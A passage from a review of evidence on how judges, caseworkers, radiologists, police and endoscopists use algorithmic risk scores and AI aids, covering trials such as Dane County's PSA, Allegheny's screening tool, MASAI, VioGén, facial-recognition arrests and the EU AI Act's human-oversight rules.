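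Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges. The judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. The recommendations did have some influence on the judges, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from "release" to "detain".

To test whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, as in the New York simulation. Here too, chance largely decided which judge heard a case, so the researchers could use the more lenient judges' results to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose that judges who release 90% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 95% see it in 15%. Extending that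 trend gives an estimate of 16% if a judge released all low-scoring defendants.

By this measure, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, for defendants with similar-looking records, and had spent about as many years on the bench. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they seem to have used private information better.

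The evidence for this comes from a second set of models, which predicted each group's decisions using only the facts in the score. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, which suggests that the extra information mostly added noise. These judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for serious violence while on release.

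In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The score included none of these factors, so telling judges to use their own judgement about what it leaves out would be bad advice for most of them, though good for some.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so a court could not let only those judges override the score and make the others follow it. The study shows that most judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. They may still have done better than they would have without the algorithm, but the study had no judges working without the score to compare them with.

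Public pressure does not seem to produce better overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Holding people accountable for accuracy has reduced over-reliance in experiments, but voters hold judges accountable mainly for visible errors.

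### A randomised trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial included the comparison that the override study lacked. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at randomly selected bail hearings. The PSA is the transparent points score described at the start, and it came with a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. The data are a slightly updated version of those Imai and others analysed in 2023. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted how often judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation with and without seeing it.

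| | Judge could not see the PSA | Judge could see the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Overall agreement with the PSA | 70% | 76% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation changed the result in only about six cases in a hundred. In the right-hand column, judges' decisions matched the recommendation three times in four, but most of this agreement would have happened anyway. Data from that column alone could therefore make the PSA seem more influential than it was.

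Random assignment also solves part of the selective-labels problem. The number of false positives is still unknown, but researchers can calculate the difference between the two halves of the trial. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number N would be harmless on a signature bond. N should be about the same in both halves because assignment was random. If judges give signature bonds to 600 harmless people without the score and 580 with it, the false positives are N − 600 and N − 580, so the score has added 20 false positives whatever N is.

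Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judges' accuracy when they received the PSA. They also estimated that following the PSA in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed.

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than their algorithm, but they made a different comparison, with judges and algorithm at the same release rate. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. A harsher policy will usually produce more false positives, even if it ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. A county could have set a more lenient cut-off for the PSA, and the Dane County result does not show how well that would have worked.

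Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide the same cases from the facts used by the PSA. It was harsher than the judges and made more mistakes. This is only weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers tested one older model with one set of instructions and gave it none of the other information available at a hearing.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, the share who received signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change. The share of cases with new criminal activity was 28% with the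 PSA and 27% without it.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail itself may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way. Even a perfect score could therefore have prevented misconduct by at most about 5% of those arrested.

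On either explanation, persuading judges to follow the PSA more closely would have achieved little. The trial may also understate how much the score influenced them. The same judge could hear cases with and without it, and a judge who has seen hundreds of score sheets may start to weigh a criminal record as the PSA does, even without a sheet.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to examine what people do when a score is plainly wrong, which none of these court studies shows.

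Hotline workers in Allegheny County decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which used two models to estimate how likely each child was to enter foster care and how likely someone was to report the child again. The tool converted the estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the family. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

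The county described the model publicly, but it was much less transparent in use than a court checklist. It combined many records on welfare, crime and health into one score, and a worker could not easily see which records had produced that score.

The fault made some database searches wrongly return zero, so the model calculated scores as if certain events in a family's history had never happened. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the worker saw.

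Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could sometimes notice that a score did not fit the case. This result is much more encouraging than those of the experiments in which people accepted planted errors.

But workers who never looked at the score would have produced a similar pattern, because they would have investigated more of the families with alarming records, whose correct scores were high. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found a marked change in decisions after the tool arrived, so at least some workers were using it. The data still can't show how many wrong scores workers recognised as wrong and how many they disregarded without checking. The recalculated scores are imperfect too, because they sometimes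 used information that the county received only after the call, such as a change in who the suspected abuser was.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of human errors in sentencing recommendations in Maryland. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high by mistake, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were too low by mistake. People may therefore catch errors in one direction better than in the other, and a single rate of over-reliance would not show this difference.

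### Two trials in child protection

Catching wrong scores is only useful if the aid improves decisions when it works properly. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether an algorithm improved decisions by randomly giving some child-protection workers access to it when they decided which reports to investigate. The sample was 4,681, according to a summary of the paper.

Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 29%. The researchers also report that the benefits were larger for disadvantaged groups and that the agency investigated or monitored Black children less. Injury admissions are a more convincing outcome than most available in criminal justice, because an agency's decisions affect how often it records abuse but have much less influence on whether a doctor admits a child with a broken arm. Such admissions are rare, so a fall of 29% may represent a small number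 of children.

Grimon and Mills found that workers looked more carefully at other information the algorithm had drawn their attention to, instead of simply following its recommendations. This could make them better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more willing to accept it. It also means that how often people follow an aid can be a poor measure of its usefulness. For example, a high score may lead a worker to look up the family's history and make a better decision, even if that decision is not to investigate.

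A second trial took place in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months. For some of these, supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but did little differently in lower-risk cases. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

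A drop in later reports is harder to interpret than a drop in injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the reported family, so reports about that family may fall even if foster care is not better for the child. The services could also have reduced reports by preventing harm. The trial measures the combined effect of having the score, which includes the changes in both foster care and services.

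### Mammograms with AI support

The largest trial of an aid in use took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram in one group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Unlike the court checklists, this kind of image analysis is a black box to its users.

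Earlier results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed that the new arrangement reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and led to the detection of 29% more cancers. But we can't tell from these figures alone whether screening had improved, because the additional cancers might have been harmless and the single reader might have missed dangerous ones.

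The latest results address the second worry with a count of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) found that AI support was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, in a trial of 105,934 women.

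These rates imply about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial therefore shows that AI support did not make screening much worse on this measure, but it does not show that AI support prevented interval cancers.

The clearer improvement was in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to epocrates. Specificity, the share of healthy women who get a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 263 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers differed by only 11. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused trouble, and the trial's results so far cannot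 distinguish between the two.

The trial also provides indirect evidence about reliance. If radiologists had often accepted the AI's false marks, they should have called back more healthy women for tests, which would have lowered specificity. If they had missed many cancers that the AI left unmarked, interval cancers should have risen. On balance, neither happened. This is consistent with the experiments in which planted errors misled radiologists, because an aid can mislead them in some cases and still prevent more mistakes than it causes.

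Gommers and colleagues tested the whole arrangement at once, so it is unclear from their results how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from concentrating attention on the riskiest images. A hospital that used the same software only to mark images might not get the same results.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

A trial that compares screening with and without AI can miss a gradual decline in doctors' ability to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this decline among doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking possible growths on the video during the examination.

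Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that Budzyń and colleagues used data from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres began using AI routinely in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies done before AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

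The doctors may have lost skill, but nobody randomly assigned them to use AI for three months or go without it, so other changes over the same winter could also explain the result. The later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors might have been busier. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which makes some differences less likely to explain the result, but they could not adjust for everything. Scimex notes that the researchers stressed the limits of an observational study.

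Even if the AI caused the fall in the detection rate, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Someone used to seeing a box around each suspicious growth may search less actively when no box appears, and that habit might disappear after a week without the AI. The rate could also fall because doctors had lost the ability to recognise a flat, pale growth while looking straight at it, which would be more serious and probably take longer to reverse.

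The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* draws the opposite lesson from another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and others, and calls its results reassuring. Both deskilling and learning are plausible. An aid that points out growths a doctor would have missed can teach her what to look for, as long as she keeps searching for growths herself.

In a better test, researchers would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it. Following them for a few more months would show whether any loss was temporary. Researchers could also show the doctors recorded examinations and ask about particular spots on the screen, to distinguish failing to look at a spot from failing to recognise what is there.

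How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how often doctors have to work without the aid. Suppose AI raises detection by 3 percentage points when it is on, and the habit of using it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a whole would then be worse off if more than a third of colonoscopies took place without AI. A hospital that always uses the AI would benefit, but would be badly prepared for a breakdown.

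### Why the sectors differ

The aids in child protection and breast screening changed outcomes, while those in Virginia and Dane County changed decisions but had no clear effect on outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Opacity does not explain this pattern. The court scores were simple checklists, while the hotline tool and the mammography system were much harder for their users to understand. The sectors also differ in almost every other respect, so the comparison doesn't show that opacity helps. It does show that a transparent score can fail to improve decisions and an opaque aid can succeed, depending on the information it adds and what people can do with it.

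The court scores mostly summarised a criminal record that the judge could already read. They may have weighed the record more consistently, but they added few facts. The Allegheny tool searched records that a hotline worker had no time to read in full, and the mammography system examined every image separately from the radiologist. The formula for overlapping evidence predicts this difference, because even an accurate aid adds little if it repeats what its user already knows.

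The actions available to decision-makers also differ. A radiologist who spots a cancer can usually get the patient treated, and a caseworker can send someone to a child's home. A Dane County judge could choose between two kinds of bond, and the researchers estimated that this choice made no difference to the behaviour of 95% of people.

The kind of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a right answer to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best model will often be wrong. Judges' frequent overrides fit this pattern. The child-protection trials are a partial exception. Workers made good use of a forecast, perhaps because it prompted them to look for facts they could check.

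We can't tell from most of these studies how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. A trial that withholds the aid at random measures only its net effect, in which helpful and harmful changes of mind offset each other. Outcomes in Dane County could have stayed the same because judges hardly responded to the score, or because it corrected some decisions and worsened as many others. To find out which happened, a court would have to ask judges for a provisional decision before showing them the score, as well as withhold the score from some hearings at random. Even then, because of the selective-labels problem, we couldn't tell whether some of the changes were right.

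## Reported failures and the legal duty of human oversight

Reports of failures can show how a particular mistake happened, which trials of decision aids seldom do. They describe how one wrong output came to harm a person, and the causes they identify often have little to do with the aid.

### A low score in Madrid

In 2022, police in Madrid used VioGén to assess how much protection Lobna Hemid needed from her husband. Spain has used the system since 2007 to estimate whether a man will attack his partner again. An officer went through 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the husband had used a weapon, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband was released the next day after a night in custody, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then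 her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

Protection depends on the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest scores, while women with the highest may get an alarm button or a guard at the house. Prosecutors and judges also receive the score. The officer knew the answers he had entered, but the exact formula was secret, so he could not see how they had produced a rating of "low".

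Officers can change the rating but keep it in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms. The figure suggests over-reliance but doesn't establish it. Dane County's judges usually agreed with the PSA even when they couldn't see it, and Spanish officers might likewise have rated many of these women the same way without the tool. Measuring over-reliance requires knowing how often officers kept a rating despite a good reason to doubt it, and nobody outside the ministry can work that out. The ministry didn't take up Eticas' offer of a free internal audit, so Eticas studied the system from outside, without access to the relevant data. An expert told the BBC, in *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, that there were no good answers about how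 the police use the tool.

A risk score can be informative even if many of the women killed had a low rating, so Hemid's death does not prove that VioGén predicts badly. Suppose it rates 90,000 women as low risk and 10,000 as high risk, and partners kill one in 5,000 of the first group and one in 1,000 of the second. The high-risk women are five times as likely to be killed, yet 18 of the 28 victims had a low rating. A better model would reduce that number. More protection for everyone rated low might too, but that depends on police budgets. The husband's release was a separate decision. Spain overhauled the system in January 2025 (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

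### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

American police use facial recognition to search a database for faces that resemble a suspect in a photo or video. The software returns similar faces whether or not the offender is in the database, so most or all of its results are innocent people, as ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* points out. (The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, has represented some of those arrested.) An officer can compare a result with the suspect's image, but she can't tell from the comparison how many other people look just as similar.

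A January 2025 Washington Post investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that some officers had arrested people without independent evidence against them, and that most of these arrests broke their department's rules. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

This is the clearest example of over-reliance among these cases, because the officers were supposed to look for other evidence and didn't. Police departments and vendors routinely warn that a match is not a positive identification, a warning similar to the disclaimer that Leslie recommends for public bodies. ACLU of Minnesota argues that the wrongful arrests show this policy doesn't work. The arrests do show that the warning isn't enough, but we can't tell from them how often it worked, because no lawsuit follows when an officer heeds it and drops a false lead.

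Other officers sought more evidence by showing a witness the matched photo among several others. At least seven wrongful arrests followed line-ups of this kind. If the matched man is innocent, a witness who guesses among six photos will pick him one time in six. But the software chose him from a huge database because he looks like the thief. If the other five men look less like the thief, the witness will pick him much more often. An officer who treats the match and the witness's choice as separate evidence counts the same resemblance twice.

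The software may also contribute to wrongful arrests. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that most of the known victims are Black, which the ACLU attributes to biased algorithms. It also notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups in US government tests. Even an unbiased algorithm would return a convincing lookalike in some searches, which can mislead a witness.

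Detroit changed its rules after three facial recognition misidentifications. Under a 2024 settlement, its police may not arrest someone on the strength of a match alone, or of a line-up that follows directly from one. This rule applies whether or not an officer notices that a match is wrong. Searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. We can't tell from this figure how many wrongful arrests the fall in searches prevented, or how many crimes went unsolved because of it.

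### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit claims by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* cites a parliamentary report which found that parents with low incomes, single parents and parents with a foreign nationality got higher scores from 2016 onward.

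A civil servant then reviewed the claims with high scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewer was not told why a claim had scored high. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits, which ruined many of them and led to a scandal that brought down the government.

Opacity did some harm here. A reviewer or parent who had seen that the parent's nationality had raised her score could have objected. Opacity also made the model hard to doubt, because reviews would seem to confirm whatever the model flagged. If 30% of all claims contained a small mistake, reviewers would find mistakes in about 300 of 1,000 claims flagged at random.

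But the model predicted inaccuracy, and a parent who adds up her hours wrongly has not committed fraud. The law and the officials who applied it turned such mistakes into ruinous debts. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, examines how this could have happened. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the inquiry heard that the government's priority had moved from helping people to preventing fraud, cuts had left less help for those who struggled with the forms, and stricter legislation had led agencies to punish mistakes that were often innocent. The courts upheld the harsh results, as BTW Media notes in its account of the inquiry.

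A perfectly accurate model would have found more of the innocent mistakes, and under the same law it might have ruined more families. The model would still have caused the discrimination. If reviewers had rejected every unfair flag, fewer foreign parents would have faced scrutiny, but a parent who had made a real mistake on her form would still have owed the same debt.

### A lie detector with a secret error rate

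In a trial that ended in 2019, iBorderCtrl used an animated border guard to question travellers on video while software looked for signs of lying. The European Union spent €4.5 million on it. The public record contains no traced case of a guard who followed a wrong result, so it provides little evidence about over-reliance. It does document an attempt to find out how often the software was wrong.

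Patrick Breyer, a digital-rights activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency in November 2018 for the preliminary results, the ethics report and the legal assessment. According to ARTICLE 19, a free-expression campaign group, officials refused, saying disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests. Breyer sued. In 2021 the EU's General Court allowed access to general discussion of such technology, but not to information about iBorderCtrl's own reliability, including its false positives, or about the risk of discrimination. Breyer writes in *iBorderCtrl* that he published redacted documents and appealed. According to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, the Court of Justice ruled on the appeal on 7 September 2023 and still did not grant full access.

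The false positive rate is the most important fact about a lie detector at a border, because nearly everyone there is honest. Companies could publish this rate without revealing how the software works, which a competitor might copy. Keeping the rate secret mainly protects the product from criticism.

### What case reports leave out

A case report can prove that a certain kind of failure is possible. The arrests showed that some police officers will treat a lookalike as proof, and departments now know that a line-up is a poor check on a match.

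The reports can't show how common the failure is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, while Biometric Update describes Robert Dillon, who sued in Florida, as the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested. Both counts are probably too low. Miami's police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, but fewer than 7% of defendants learned about the search, according to the AI Incident Database. If one in 20 of those arrests was a mistake, Miami alone would have had about nine wrongful arrests, as many as the lower national count. If one in 200 was a mistake, it would have had about one.

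Each system also produces one kind of error that attracts attention and another that doesn't. The murder of a woman with a low VioGén score makes the news, but not the case of a woman who got an alarm button she never needed, or of one whose husband stayed away because police were watching the house. With facial recognition, wrongful arrests become public, but nobody hears about burglars whom officers missed because they ignored a match, rightly or wrongly. A collection of case reports would therefore make VioGén look too lenient and facial recognition too harsh, even if each system made equal numbers of errors in both directions.

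Reports of failures also omit the errors an aid prevented. Witnesses picked the wrong person from line-ups long before facial recognition existed, and officers sent women home to violent men before Spain had a risk questionnaire. Only a comparison group could show whether such errors have become rarer.

### Loomis and the written warning

The best-known court ruling on a secret risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to a charge involving the car. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. ProPublica reported that the judge said COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis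 argued that using the score violated his right to due process because he could not challenge a secret calculation.

All seven justices rejected his argument. They held that he had been able to check the answers on the questionnaire, although not the weights. But they also ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide how severe a sentence should be or treat it as the deciding factor, and must explain the other factors behind the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions. According to CloudNine, a legal-technology company, these include warnings that the weights are secret and that no check of the score's accuracy on people in Wisconsin has been completed.

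Katherine Freeman argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court failed to protect defendants' rights. The cautions do seem a weak remedy. A judge who reads them has reasons to doubt the score but doesn't learn how often it is wrong, or for which defendants, so she can only trust it a little less in every case. Checking the score on Wisconsin defendants would have been more useful than warning judges that this hadn't been done, and the state could have done it without seeing the formula.

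Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with the result but wrote that a court using such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning about it on the record. This would give an appeal court something to examine, but a judge could still reach a decision because of the score and then find other reasons for it.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates decision aids before they cause harm. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk, including polygraphs and similar tools, and systems that assess whether someone will offend again or become a victim of crime. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples, includes domestic-violence risk scores and systems that estimate reoffending for criminal courts, so it covers tools like VioGén and COMPAS. The Commission's *Migration, asylum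 and border control management* gives the example of a system that analyses a traveller's answers and shows the officer a credibility indicator, which is close to what iBorderCtrl tested.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

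The article doesn't mention algorithm aversion. An agency could therefore frighten its staff into ignoring a good aid, make worse decisions as a result, and still claim to have dealt with the one bias the article names. The wording about awareness is also easy to satisfy. The American officers who called a match certain had presumably read the standard warning, and they might have passed a test of their awareness.

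For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Two officers would be comparing the same two photos, so a lookalike good enough to fool the first will often fool the second. If each officer wrongly confirmed three in ten lookalikes, both would be fooled by more than nine in a hundred, the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. A second officer would add much more by checking where the suspect was that day. The Act exempts policing and border control from the two-person rule where national or EU law treats it as disproportionate.

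Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the "main elements of the decision" were. A Spanish woman could use this right to learn that she lacked protection because of a low score. That would be an improvement, since only 35% of women know their score, according to Eticas. But the article does not clearly entitle her to the weights, so she might still not know which answer made the difference.

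The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses described here, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. A system already in use by then is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore run its present risk score for almost four more years without meeting Article 14. The regulation did not postpone the right in Article 86, but that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were postponed. It is therefore unclear how much use anyone can make of the right before December 2027.

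### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, whose experiments with Chen found that people could not tell how accurate a risk score was, thinks that rules like Article 14 rest on the false assumption that people can provide the oversight required. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 40 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He finds that people are unable to provide this oversight, and that the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security about adopting faulty or controversial algorithms.

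The second flaw also affects who takes the blame. If the law makes an officer responsible for catching VioGén's mistakes, that officer becomes the obvious person to blame for Hemid's death. The people who chose the formula, kept it secret and set the level of protection for a low score can point out that the officer was free to change the score.

Green concludes that the burden should fall on institutions, not that officials should simply follow the algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

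For some tasks, he asks too much of oversight, because a reviewer who blocks a third of an aid's errors may be worth having. The hotline workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones. But a reviewer also rejects good advice, and in most of the experiments described earlier the aid alone did better than the person using it.

A stronger reply is that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", and regulators could insist on evidence that they can, which is much of what Green wants. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An agency could avoid some of that difficulty by measuring reviewers' results instead of their understanding. It could mix 200 old cases with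 known answers into their work, with wrong advice on 40 of them.

Suppose the reviewers correct 12 of the 40 wrong recommendations and overturn 8 of the 160 right ones, a net gain of four correct decisions. But if the real system is wrong only 5% of the time, reviewers working at the same rates would correct 3 errors in 200 cases and overturn 9 or 10 right answers. A regulator who looked only at the 12 corrections would approve an arrangement that makes decisions worse, unless the errors the reviewers catch are much more harmful than the ones they add. The agency could then restrict overrides to cases where the reviewer has a fact that the system lacks, and test again.

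Such a test would suit facial recognition, because police can use photos of people they have already identified. It would be much harder to run on VioGén. If an officer raises a woman's rating from low to high and her husband then leaves her alone, no one can tell from her file whether the officer corrected a mistake or the patrols kept the husband away.

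## Pooled analyses and other ways of combining person and machine

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so it gives a better idea of what usually happens than an agency's test of its own reviewers, which covers one group of people using one aid. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI.

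The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores (their typical spread). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 percentage points.

People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on average. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone:

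| Experiments | Average difference from the better party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Bail, diagnosis and lie detection belong in the second row. The result for creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although it differs significantly from the result for choices.

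The last two rows show the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it, but stubbornness alone would produce a similar pattern. The doctor in the worked example is right 75% of the time and usually keeps her own answer. With a model that is right 70% of the time, she would be right about 76.5% of the time, slightly more often than either alone. With the 87% model, she treats advice in exactly the same way but reaches only 80%, seven points below the model alone. Her reluctance to change her answer therefore lowers her accuracy much more when the model is stronger than she is.

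In the bird-image task, people were 9 points more accurate with the model than without it. They would have gained less than half a point if they had treated advice as the doctor does, so such stubbornness can't be the whole explanation.

The gain of 0.64 over people alone is probably an overestimate. Small experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish successes but not failures. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the machine. That comparison is demanding, though, because the researchers knew from the results which was better. A hospital that has never tested its aid on local patients doesn't know whether to prefer the aid or its doctors.

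In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The disappointing average therefore applies to AI that advises people, and other arrangements might do better.

### Newer systems and the missing feedback

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35), although only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced that second difference to −0.20.

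The pattern has therefore held despite a change of technology, but the same team found it both times using much the same method. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second AI model matched 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and most of the disagreements occurred because it couldn't open the full text. *AutoAnalysis* leaves out simple predictive models, so it provides no further evidence about scores like the PSA or COMPAS.

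The result for explanations did change. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer data people gained more over working alone when the AI's advice came with an explanation. As with Lai and Tan's heatmap, this may only mean that people followed the AI more often, which would improve their results because the AI was usually more accurate than they were in decision tasks.

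Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, attribute the poor results to the design of the experiments. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical participant had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the studies told participants whether they had been right, and without that feedback, people can't learn when to trust the AI.

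With explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did worse by 0.31 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but this figure comes from only 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may also have differed in other ways.

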